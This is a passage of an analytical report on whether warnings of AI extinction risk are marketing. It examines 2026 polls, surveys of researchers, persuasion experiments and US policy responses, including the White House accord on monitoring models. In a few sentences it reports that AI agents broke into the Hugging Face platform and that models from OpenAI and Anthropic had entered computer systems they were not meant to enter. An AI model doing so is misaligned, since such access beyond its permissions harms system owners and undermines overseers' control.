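Most of the dismissals don't address either question. Amodei's motives, the priorities of newspapers and Nvidia's revenue have no bearing on whether a failure would be recoverable. Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI as normal technology addresses both questions, which is one reason it deserves more attention than the charge that warnings about AI risk are marketing.

The percentages come from one podcast, whose host chooses the guests, and values might matter more in a parliament or a trade union. Language models also did most of the analysis. Two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of 200 arguments that the models had extracted, but this check did not cover how the models classified the disagreements.

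### Repeating insiders' estimates

Critics of the September 2026 coverage say reporters repeated insiders' estimates of the chance of extinction without examining them. According to Prospect, hardly anyone asked where Coxon's and Hubinger's claims came from, because people assumed those who build the technology must know best. On the BBC's Newsnight on 9 September, the presenter, Victoria Derbyshire, could only reply "Wow. Oh my god" when Geoffrey Hinton called Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% "not unreasonable".

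The complaint about that exchange is fair. Derbyshire could have asked what the estimate was based on, or why it was so much higher than the median estimates in the 2022 forecasting tournament. She could also have mentioned that Hubinger thought the risk from present models was low. But one interview doesn't show how common the fault was. To measure that, a researcher could collect the articles that quoted Hubinger's number and count how many included his reasons, his caveats or anyone else's estimate.

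Prospect argues that a response to such claims should address their framing rather than their probabilities. That may be right about the industry's influence over public debate, but it can't be right about the danger, because if the chance of extinction really were 10%, describing it differently would not reduce it.

Reporters relied on insiders long before September. Brennen and Nielsen found this in 2018, when executives mostly had products to announce. Journalists are aware of the problem. *The AI stories we tell* (2026) describes a March 2026 Reuters Institute event where speakers discussed what is missing from coverage of AI.

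Reporters had an alternative to insiders' estimates in September. METR and Redwood Research had published their analysis of the Hugging Face attack two weeks before Hinton's interview, and anyone could use OpenAI's own report to check its account of the agents' actions.

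## Surveys and experiments on belief in AI risk

Calling the warnings hype has not persuaded most people. Several polls in September 2026, soon after Coxon resigned and Amodei asked for a slower pace, found that most Americans were worried about serious harm from AI. Most also had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

### How many people are worried

The polling firm Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults online for Politico over three days, starting on 13 September, the day after Amodei's essay. TheBlaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Another 15% saw a very small risk and 7% saw none, according to 72news.ru's *Опрос Politico показал опасения американцев перед искусственным интеллектом*. In total, 63% saw at least a moderate risk and 22% saw a very small risk or none.

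Public First also asked whether AI development should pause or continue, and 48% of Americans chose a pause while 31% chose to continue. The wording may have affected this result, because choosing a pause also meant agreeing that AI is already good enough, so someone who found today's AI both disappointing and dangerous had no suitable answer.

The firm asked 12,407 people in Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain the same questions. Irtafax reports that between 55% and 65% in each country saw at least a moderate risk. On average, 12% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, so Americans were more likely than most to give that answer.

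CBS News and YouGov interviewed 2,051 American adults on 16–18 September, with a margin of error of 2.5 percentage points. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most respondents worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and a larger share worried that people would use AI to harm others. Very few wanted to stop AI completely. Most thought the United States had to develop it faster than China, but they still wanted companies to slow down.

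Later that month, Quinnipiac University in Connecticut asked people how concerned they were that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Its *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 38% were very concerned, 35% were somewhat concerned, and 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all. The poll surveyed 1,202 adults on 24–27 September and had a margin of error of 3.5 points, according to Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI’s Potential Threat to Humanity*.

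Two polls from earlier in the year also worded their questions differently. In Jain (2026), *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, 27% of 3,008 registered voters said human extinction because of AI was likely. Fox News' *Voters expect AI to transform our lives* reports that 52% of 1,004 registered voters were extremely or very concerned that AI would eventually take control of humans.

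| Poll, 2026 | Answer | Share of Americans |
|---|---|---|
| Politico, September | AI will almost certainly destroy humanity | 17% |
| The Argument (Jain), May–June | Extinction because of AI is likely | 27% of registered voters |
| Fox News, February–March | Extremely or very concerned that AI will take control of humans | 52% of registered voters |
| Politico, September | At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 63% |
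| Quinnipiac, September | Very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival | 73% |

The polls were taken at different times, but their wording probably explains most of the difference in their results. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% could reasonably answer "somewhat concerned", so Quinnipiac's 73% doesn't measure the share of Americans who expect a catastrophe.

Respondents also face no consequences for telling a pollster that extinction is likely. In Jain's poll, only 6% of voters listed AI among their two most important issues, and a quarter of all those polled called extinction likely but left AI off that list. Some of them may have given a dramatic answer without thinking much about it. Others may expect extinction to be far away, or doubt that any politician could prevent it.

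Gallup found that in 34 of the 37 countries it polled, more adults expressed positive feelings about AI than negative ones (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). This is compatible with the Politico results, since someone can enjoy using a chatbot and still fear what its successors might do.

Neil Chilson, who leads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, an American think tank, considers the Politico results a typical technology panic. He points out that in every country surveyed except Spain, at least a third of respondents rarely or never used AI. Dima (2026) reports in *Cursa pentru inteligența artificială începe să sperie* that he thinks people have become afraid of AI before gaining much experience with it, and that the experience will come. If he is right, people who use AI every day should be much less afraid than people who don't, and Politico could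 check this by comparing the two groups' answers. But using a chatbot to write emails teaches people little about what a swarm of agents might do, so calm users would not necessarily be better judges of the danger.

### Why people can fear AI and distrust its makers

In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 45% had none at all. Only 3% trusted them a lot. Since 73% were concerned about human survival, many people must have held both views. If A is the share who are concerned and B the share who distrust the leaders, the share who do both is at least

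A + B − 100% = 73% + 74% − 100% = 47%

So nearly half of Americans, at the very least, fear that AI could threaten human survival and distrust the people who are building it.

People can distrust AI companies and also believe that AI is dangerous. Someone who thinks a chemical company is greedy and careless has more reason to worry about living next to its factory. A Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults, which ended on 20 September, fits this explanation. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society, so they don't think the danger is imaginary.

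People may also fear what the companies' leaders and customers will do with AI more than they fear AI acting by itself. When Quinnipiac asked people which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. Distrust of executives would especially increase the first fear.

People can believe AI companies' warnings without trusting the companies to deal with the danger. In a Quinnipiac poll, 86% of Americans said they wanted AI companies to have to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development.

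Low trust in AI executives is therefore poor evidence that people accept the marketing claim.

### Do people think the warnings are sincere?

In its poll for Politico, Public First asked whether the staff of AI laboratories really believed their own fears that "AI will kill us all" or were voicing them to promote their products. In all six countries, people leaned towards thinking the warnings were sincere, according to Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*. Americans who voted for Trump in 2024 were more likely than those who voted for Kamala Harris to call the warnings marketing.

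Digi24 reports which way people leaned but gives no percentages, so the majority who chose sincerity may be large or small. The question was also about staff rather than executives. Coxon had resigned a few days earlier, and people who believed him may have been much more suspicious of Amodei or Altman, who still run their companies. A better poll would ask separately about executives, current employees, former employees and academics.

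Asking respondents to choose between sincerity and marketing also leaves out Serazio's view that a warning can be sincere and still help sell AI. Respondents who agreed with him would have had to pick whichever seemed more important.

People who call the warnings marketing may still be afraid of AI. Trump voters were more likely than Harris voters to call them marketing, but 61% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, compared with 72% of Harris voters. In each group, 17% thought it would almost certainly happen. To find out whether the marketing claim reassures anyone, Politico would have to compare the fears of people who chose "marketing" with those of people who chose "sincere", ideally within each party.

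These findings are less useful for understanding the effect of market framing. Pollsters could measure that effect by asking whether the profits and share prices of companies like Nvidia make people feel safer about AI, or by telling half the respondents about Nvidia's latest financial results before asking everyone how worried they are about AI.

### Liberals have become more worried

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives in the United States were concerned in 2023 that AI would cause the end of humanity. By 2026, the share had risen to 61% among liberals and was 44% among conservatives.

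Pew Research Center surveys, which ask whether people are more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, show an even clearer split. *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that the share of liberal Democrats who were more concerned rose from 45% in 2023 to 63% in June 2026, while the share among conservative Republicans fell by 14 points. These changes cancelled out, leaving the figure for all Americans at 52% in both years. That figure had risen earlier, from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in 2023. ChatGPT was already out at the time of the 2022 survey, but the open letters of March and May 2023 came between the two surveys.

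Conservatives therefore became less worried about AI in daily life but hardly less worried about extinction. In the Fox News poll, very conservative voters were the group most concerned that AI would take control of humans, at 63%. But in September, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that only 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 53% of Democrats. Republicans may have changed their minds between March and September, but the wording probably matters too. Conservatives care a great deal about freedom, which a machine that takes control of people would threaten, while the phrase "AI risks" may remind them of Democrats' proposals for regulation.

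Pew did its survey in June, before Trump attacked the September warnings, so his attacks can't have caused the divide in its figures. His argument that America must win the AI race appeals to many Republicans. In a poll of 2,140 adults on 24–28 September by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 63% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats worried about losing that race to other countries. Even so, 64% of all Americans thought AI was developing too fast, according to Interfax.

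If party loyalty increasingly determines what people think about AI, polls will become a worse guide to how they judge the evidence. A Democrat may believe a warning and a Republican may reject it mainly because Trump calls it a hoax.

### What AI researchers think

Scott Alexander answered the claim that AI risk is marketing partly by citing a survey of AI researchers, since most of them don't run AI companies. The research group AI Impacts has done the largest surveys of this kind. In 2023 it asked 2,778 researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Between 41.2% and 51.4% put the chance above 10%, depending on how the question was worded (Felton 2024, *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity*).

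Felton calls 5% the average answer, but it was the median, so about half of the researchers gave 5% or less. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) notes that the mean was 16.2% for the version of the question that 1,321 of them answered. The mean was much higher because some researchers gave very high numbers. Both figures are accurate, so a writer can quote the mean to alarm people or the median to calm them.

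Only about 15% of the researchers AI Impacts invited took part, and the rest may have different views. Suppose 41% of those who answered put the risk above 10%, but only half as many of those who didn't answer would have done so. The share among everyone invited would then be

0.15 × 41% + 0.85 × 20.5% ≈ 24%

The survey could also understate concern about extinction. People who find the idea silly may ignore the survey, but so may people who are too busy or don't want to put their fears in writing. Kestin and Soares add that researchers who think AI is very dangerous may avoid careers in building it, which would make estimates from the field too low.

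AI Impacts surveyed 1,580 researchers again in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026. They answered before DeepSeek released R1 and more than a year and a half before the attack on Hugging Face. Their answers can show that researchers were worried before this year's warnings, but not how researchers reacted to those warnings.

In a more recent but much smaller survey, the news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers online between 1 and 9 October 2026, all of whom had published or contributed to work on AI. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that nearly 40% wanted slower development of the most advanced systems. It was very plausible to 30.4% that a system capable of recursive self-improvement would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, somewhat plausible to 33.3%, and not at all plausible to 7.8%.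 *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), published in November, reports that more than half of the researchers in a new survey, apparently the same one, favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

More of these researchers expected AI to have a good effect on humanity in the long run (48.5%) than a bad one (29.1%). They also disagreed about what AI can do now. Just over half (52.4%) said that artificial general intelligence would take a fundamental breakthrough, while 22.3% thought it already existed.

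Even a random sample of 103 people would have a margin of error of almost 10 percentage points, and this sample was probably not random. Playtech doesn't report how many researchers Cybernews invited. If Cybernews invited 5,000, the 103 who replied could be very different from the rest.

Opinion inside the companies is even harder to measure. The BBC has reported on anonymous sceptics in the AI laboratories, so Coxon and Hubinger don't speak for everyone there. But a few employees can't show whether most of their colleagues agree with them. The 1,100 signatures on July's open letter on pacing AI show only that many employees were worried enough to sign. An anonymous survey of all staff, run by someone outside the company, would be much better evidence.

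### Do warnings of extinction distract people?

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested the distraction claim on more than 10,000 ordinary readers in the United States and Britain.

Some participants saw headlines presenting AI as a catastrophic risk. Others saw headlines about present dangers, such as discrimination and misinformation, or about the benefits of AI. Hoes and Gilardi then compared how worried the groups were about catastrophe and about present harms. If the distraction claim were right about readers, the first group should have been less worried about present harms than the others.

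The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* reports that headlines about AI catastrophe made participants more afraid of it. Participants still worried much more about present harms, such as biased decisions and lost jobs, than about extinction.

This is the best direct evidence against the distraction claim, because the experiments varied what people read, while the earlier studies of searches and grants could only look for correlations. The university's account gives the direction of the effects but not their size, and an experiment can miss a small effect. If 1,000 people read one set of headlines and another 1,000 read a different set, chance alone can easily produce a gap of about four percentage points between the groups. A headline that reduced concern about bias by two points could go unnoticed, and a year of such headlines might have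 a larger effect.

Reading a few headlines in an online survey is also very different from following the news for months. The more serious problem is that Hoes and Gilardi measured worry, while the distraction claim is mostly about priorities. People can worry about two dangers at once, but a parliament that spends its time on one bill has less time for another. Kayser-Bril's complaint was about the AI Act and European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen, and an experiment on ordinary readers can't show what influences her. Researchers could test the distraction claim better by showing people warnings over several months and then asking them to divide a fixed budget between preventing extinction and reducing present harms.

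American opinion since 2023 gives some support to Hoes and Gilardi. Liberals became much more worried about extinction, and Democrats became more worried about other harms. The share of Democrats who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 58% in 2024 to 75% in 2026, according to Pew. In an Associated Press poll, about two thirds of Democrats were highly concerned about AI's effect on the environment, up from about half in 2025, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. Each fear might have grown even faster on its own, but neither seems to have replaced the other.

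Talk of extinction may also be too weak to crowd out other messages. In *From catastrophic to concrete*, the Centre for Future Generations, the Seismic Foundation and Blue State report testing messages about AI on 1,063 people to find which themes could move the public to act. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. They suggest this is because people avoid thinking about death, find exponential growth hard to imagine and can't connect extinction to their own lives. The same reasons may explain why so many of Jain's voters expected extinction but didn't rank AI among their most important issues.

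### A talk at Harvard

On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares gave a talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has warned about superintelligence for many years. He spoke for about 13 minutes, discussed objections with Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department for about 35 minutes, and then took questions. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after the event.

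Participants chose one of seven ranges for the likelihood that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, assuming that companies could develop it largely unimpeded. Among the 89 who answered both times, the median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, but the average, calculated from the middle of each range, rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of these participants, 29 raised their estimates, 6 lowered them and 54 kept them the same.

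People who knew least about the subject changed their minds most. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about it, 60% gave a higher estimate afterwards and nobody gave a lower one. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have found some of the objections more convincing, but two people are far too few to establish that.

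The audience had chosen to attend a talk about the end of humanity, and its median estimate beforehand was ten times that of the AI researchers in 2023. About 180 people came, but only 89 answered both surveys. Another 40 answered only the first, and if some of them had left because they were unimpressed, the results overstate how persuasive the talk was. Soares also co-wrote the paper evaluating his own talk.

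The Harvard study also had no control group. People who have just heard a speaker argue for an hour may feel they ought to agree with him, even in an anonymous poll, and some people change their answer just because they are asked again. Kestin and Soares could have randomly assigned people to hear Soares, a critic such as Narayanan, or a talk about something else. If Narayanan moved people equally far the other way, the Harvard result would mainly show that newcomers tend to agree with whoever they have just heard.

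The survey is still decent evidence that arguments can change some newcomers' opinions for at least an evening. It can't show whether the changes last or make those opinions more accurate.

### When the speaker has something to gain

Psychologists have long studied how a speaker's interests affect what people believe, though mostly on subjects other than AI. In 1966 Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams had people read either a prosecutor's or a convicted criminal's views on how much power the courts should have. The criminal was unconvincing when he argued for weaker courts, which would have helped him, but very persuasive when he argued for stronger ones.

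An executive who says his product could kill everyone seems to be in the criminal's second position, arguing against his own interests. If the marketing claim is right, that appearance is false and makes his warning more persuasive than it should be. Coxon's case is easier to judge because resigning probably cost him a fortune. That may be one reason people in Politico's poll tended to think AI workers meant what they said.

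People who know about a speaker's interests may still trust him too much. In a 2005 experiment, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to guess the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had seen it up close. Some advisers earned more if the guess was too high, and they exaggerated the value. When they had to reveal how they were paid, they exaggerated even more, and the people they advised didn't correct for this nearly enough. Critics are right to point out what AI companies stand to gain, but telling the public may not be enough for people to discount a warning correctly.

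Estimating the number of coins in a jar is very different from judging the risk of human extinction. A more relevant experiment would give everyone the same warning about AI but randomly attribute it to a chief executive about to sell shares, an employee who has resigned or an academic with no stake in the industry. If the executive's warning were just as persuasive as the academic's, the public would be ignoring motives that ought to matter.

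Researchers could also test whether warnings make AI seem more powerful. They could give two groups of investors the same description of a model, add a warning about its dangers for one group, and ask both how capable they think the model is and how much they would pay for a share in its maker. For a third group, they could replace the warning with a statement that the model had done very well on a difficult test, to compare the effect of a warning with that of ordinary good news. If the warning raised the price investors would pay, that would support Serazio's view that fear can help to sell AI.

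## How officials and companies used the dismissals, 2025–2026

Polls in September found that most Americans feared serious harm from AI, but only a few officials decide which rules AI companies must follow. Some of those officials, including the president, called the warnings fear-mongering or a hoax while they were deciding on rules. The timing alone does not prove that the dismissals explain the decisions.

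### Sacks and Anthropic

In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote on X that AI was a "real and mysterious creature". David Sacks, who was then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, replied on 14 October that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Sacks also held the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

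Sacks invests in start-ups himself. The White House had waived ethics rules so that he could keep large investments in AI and cryptocurrency companies while advising on both. A month before his post, Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2025) announced that she and other Democrats were investigating whether he had exceeded the 130-day limit on his temporary appointment. Michigan Public (2025) quotes a critic who called the waivers a "sham", and reports that dozens of his friends in the industry defended him. Sacks said The New York Times had spent months on accusations without evidence, according to The Block's *White House AI and crypto czar David Sacks* (2025). His investments are a reason to discount his charge about Anthropic, but they don't show that it was wrong.

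Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Amodei replied on 21 October 2025 in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. He said Anthropic preferred a single federal standard to a patchwork of state laws, but had supported SB 53 because Congress was too slow. SB 53 is a California law that makes the largest developers publish their safety protocols. It exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. Anthropic, whose own revenue was then running at $7 billion a year, had proposed an early version of that exemption.

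This is a good answer to the complaint about start-ups. Amodei did not dispute that America had to stay ahead of China, but he argued that one state law for the largest companies did not threaten America's lead. He argued that the real danger was selling China chips it couldn't make itself.

On 11 December Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. In the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he justifies it by saying that AI leadership will bring the United States security and "dominance across many domains". According to AGORA's *Executive Order on Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, the order directs federal agencies to challenge state laws and restricts some federal money, including broadband grants, for states that don't comply with a national framework.

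The order came eight weeks after Sacks's post, but the policy was older than the post. Trump had told his administration to remove barriers to AI in January 2025. That summer his allies in Congress tried to pass a ten-year block on state AI laws, and the Senate rejected it 99 to 1. That defeat gave the administration a reason to try an executive order, regardless of Sacks's view of Anthropic.

One of the order's stated concerns was that some state laws were ideologically biased. This is closer to another of Sacks's complaints, that Anthropic was making "woke AI", described in 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*. States had also passed laws on discrimination by algorithms and on deepfakes, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order on National AI Policy Framework* (2025). The order therefore also threatened laws about harms that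 already exist, although Sacks had accused Anthropic of spreading fear about the future.

In February 2026 Trump and Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, blacklisted Anthropic in a dispute over the use of its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Amodei defended the company's "red lines" as American values, according to Fortune (2026). The dispute gave the administration another reason to dislike Anthropic, so not every later snub can be attributed to the belief that the company exaggerates the dangers of AI.

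### Trump's hoax

Before Trump called AI risk a hoax, he had taken part of it seriously. In June 2026 he ordered a voluntary system under which the government would examine frontier models before their release (described in the law firm Crowell & Moring's client guide, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026). He apparently did so because he was worried about hacking. According to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), officials met the largest AI companies in early August to clear up confusion about the rules.

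Trump responded to Amodei's essay on 13 September by comparing critics of AI to "very negative forces". The next day he published six posts on the subject. He called himself "the Hoax Buster" and likened the fear that AI would destroy the world to the Russia investigation, climate change and his own impeachments. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He predicted that AI and data centres would produce more growth than oil, gold or the internet, and told his critics not to "kill the Golden Goose", according to Hindustan Times' *Will be bigger than internet*.

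In another post, Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". He meant that something suspicious was going on, though others would take such a call as a sign that the executives were sincere. Trump and Sacks both opposed the rules, but their reasons conflict. Sacks thought Anthropic wanted regulation because it would profit from it, while Trump thought regulation could ruin the companies asking for it.

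Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, reports that Sacks and his podcast co-hosts had already suggested the alarm was a coordinated "psyop" tied to the elections and competition from free models. Basu thinks AI appeals to Trump because it promises a race America is winning, huge construction projects and a booming stock market.

Trump also had political and financial interests in the boom. AI had been a major driver of economic growth, and opposition to data centres had become an issue in the midterm elections. His financial disclosures for 2026 show that he had spent millions of dollars on shares in Nvidia, Microsoft, Oracle and other technology companies, according to *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda*, an article in the left-leaning magazine The New Republic.

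Trump's argument about China was selective. He said Beijing would not stand in the way of AI, but China's minister of state security had warned that weekend that AI threatened national security, according to NDTV Profit's *Trump's AI Message*. Trump saw US warnings about AI as a gift to China, but The Straits Times reported that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" for holding China back.

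Trump refused new rules after calling the danger a hoax in his posts. But he had opposed most AI regulation since returning to office, so the posts may have been a new way to defend a position he already held.

### Huang and the sale of chips

On the day of his posts, Trump called Jensen Huang during Huang's interview at a technology conference in Los Angeles. Huang put him on speakerphone, and Trump told the audience that "the robots will not be taking over". Huang agreed that there had been too much alarmism about AI and said companies could choose to pace themselves, the Los Angeles Times reported.

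Nvidia would lose sales in a slowdown, and its interests also conflict with Anthropic's position on exports. Huang had persuaded Trump to roll back a ban on selling chips to China, according to The American Conservative's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns Amid Spy Affair Scandal*, while Amodei wanted to stop such sales.

Nvidia and Anthropic also disagreed about models that anyone can download. In July, after the Chinese model Kimi K3 came close to the best American models, Nvidia and dozens of other companies urged Washington not to restrict such models. Nvidia can sell chips to everyone who runs one. Anthropic didn't sign the letter, but Amodei said he had "never advocated" a ban, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). OpenAI signed, though it was also warning about the dangers of AI. Nvidia's interests weren't simply opposed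 to Anthropic's, because in September the two were discussing whether Nvidia would invest in Anthropic's share sale.

Huang's success on exports shows that he could influence the president. But he had won the export argument before he made his remarks about alarmism, so his success isn't evidence that the remarks changed anything. A chip company can also argue for exports by citing revenue and jobs, without giving an opinion on whether AI could kill everyone.

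### The accord of 29 September

Fifteen days after the call, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Huang, Amodei, Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. The heads of Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

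The document is one page long. Each company promises four layers of control:

- It will monitor its models during training and use for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and chemistry, and prevent them from getting into computer systems they weren't meant to enter.
- An internal team will check that this monitoring works and fix any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator will check it too.
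- An independent committee of the board will oversee the controls and receive reports from the internal team and the auditor.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord leaves open whether its terms should become law "over time". Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord provides no government-appointed auditor or common testing method.

These terms are hard to reconcile with the idea that the danger is a hoax. Companies have no reason to promise to stop their models from breaking into other people's computers unless the models might do it, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's models already had. Trump also ordered officials to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", the term Coxon had used for what he feared. According to Crowell & Moring, 53% of people in one poll preferred the old name and 9% preferred the new one.

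The accord's outside auditor and meetings about standards resemble the early steps of Amodei's plan, but the accord does not limit the pace of development, as the plan was mainly meant to do. This outcome fits Huang's view that companies should pace themselves, but it also fits earlier policy under both parties. Trump had ordered a voluntary system in June, and President Biden had obtained voluntary commitments from AI companies in 2023, both before anyone called the September warnings a hoax.

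The argument about economic growth probably made a compulsory slowdown less attractive. When shares fell on 14 September, Steve Sosnick of the brokerage Interactive Brokers said that the economy had been "running hot based on AI spending", and that a rethink would affect it. But the Nasdaq had reached a record high a week before the signing, so officials weren't trying to rescue a falling market. They may still have feared causing another fall, though nothing they have published shows this.

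Competition with China had a clearer influence on policy. On 4 October 2026, Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force", led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and three other officials. Its stated purpose is to ensure that America "continues to lead the World" in AI. It must also report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by early February 2027.

The same administration has been discussing AI dangers with China. Before Trump and Xi Jinping's planned November meeting in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would work out how to warn each other about safety problems and share ways of testing advanced models. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that in September they had discussed an emergency mechanism for serious incidents, but that it wasn't yet working. Officials who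 cite the race with China to reject limits at home evidently think the two countries share some risks.

On 3 December officials met the six companies to set deadlines. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce how it will put its controls into practice. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum standards for those controls and will "aim" to have its board committee review compliance, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Missing a deadline would not break any law. At the same meeting, the companies joined officials in saying that recent AI discoveries about cryptography posed no "immediate and widespread threat". Companies that only wanted to make their products look frightening would have had little reason to say this.

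### Officials who went ahead anyway

Trump's order of December 2025 did not stop states from passing AI laws. Illinois passed a law requiring safety audits of AI. In October 2026 California enacted laws that create a process for validating AI auditors, whereas the accord leaves the companies to decide who counts as a competent auditor. Crowell & Moring attributes the wave of state laws partly to the break-ins by AI agents. Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which would also require outside evaluation.

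Democrats govern Illinois and California, and Democratic governors were already eager to show that they took the warnings seriously. So legislators may have passed these laws more for party reasons than because they had considered the hype argument and rejected it. The Senate inquiry into the break-in at Hugging Face is harder to explain that way, because a Republican, Josh Hawley, opened it. He considered the attack worth investigating while others were calling the alarm a "psyop", though he wasn't defying Trump, whose posts came shortly afterwards.

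AI companies have asked for rules that go well beyond the accord. According to Daily Sabah, OpenAI has called since 2023 for an international authority, modelled on the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, that could limit how fast AI capabilities grow. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed a body that could "slow frontier development if necessary". Companies risk little by making these requests while no government is likely to grant them, but the requests weaken the argument that Washington chose a voluntary agreement simply because the industry wanted one.

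Some critics, such as AlgorithmWatch, use the charge of hype to argue for more regulation. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging app Signal, says that "the real danger is not in the future" and points to lost jobs, surveillance and concentrated power. Sacks agrees with these critics that the warnings serve the companies, but he concludes that there should be fewer rules. Officials who see the warnings as marketing will therefore probably decide whether to regulate based on other beliefs, such as how much harm AI already does or how much regulation costs.

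### What would show that a dismissal mattered

A dismissal changed a decision only if officials would have decided differently without it. Take the order of December 2025. Let p₀ be the chance that Trump would have signed it if Sacks had never accused Anthropic of fear-mongering, and p₁ the chance that he would sign it given the accusation. If the accusation could only have made the order more likely, the chance that it made the difference, given that Trump did sign, is

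(p₁ − p₀) / p₁

If Trump was already 90% likely to sign and the accusation made his signature certain, there is only a 10% chance that it made the difference. If it raised his chance of signing from 50% to 75%, there is a one in three chance that it did. These figures are invented, but the failed attempt to block state laws that summer suggests that he was likely to sign anyway.

Drafts would be the best evidence. If a version of the order written before 14 October 2025 already contained the same measures, Sacks's post can't have produced them. If someone crossed compulsory testing out of an early draft of the accord and noted that the risk was hype, that would be strong evidence that the dismissal mattered. Memos and emails might show the same thing, but they usually become public only through lawsuits, congressional inquiries or, years later, presidential archives.

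The public record is less useful. The Office of the Federal Register's *Remarks on Signing an Executive Order* (2025) is the official transcript of what Trump said when he signed the December order. It can show which reasons he gave in public, but politicians often choose those reasons after they have decided. American companies must also report how much they spend on lobbying and on which subjects. Nvidia's reports could show that it lobbied on AI rules, but not whether its lobbyists talked about exaggerated fears or lost sales.

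Researchers could also compare the Trump administration's decisions on AI with its decisions in industries where nobody accuses companies of exaggerating their own dangers. If it removed rules just as eagerly there, it probably didn't need the hype argument to oppose rules on AI. Researchers could also check whether similar AI bills in states governed by the same party failed more often where opponents called the danger hype than where they complained only about the cost.

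Nearly every Republican senator voted against blocking state AI laws in 2025. If Congress votes on the question again, researchers could check whether senators who have since repeated the word "hoax" are more likely to have changed their votes than those who haven't. The researchers would also need to know when each senator began using the word, because some might have changed their minds first.
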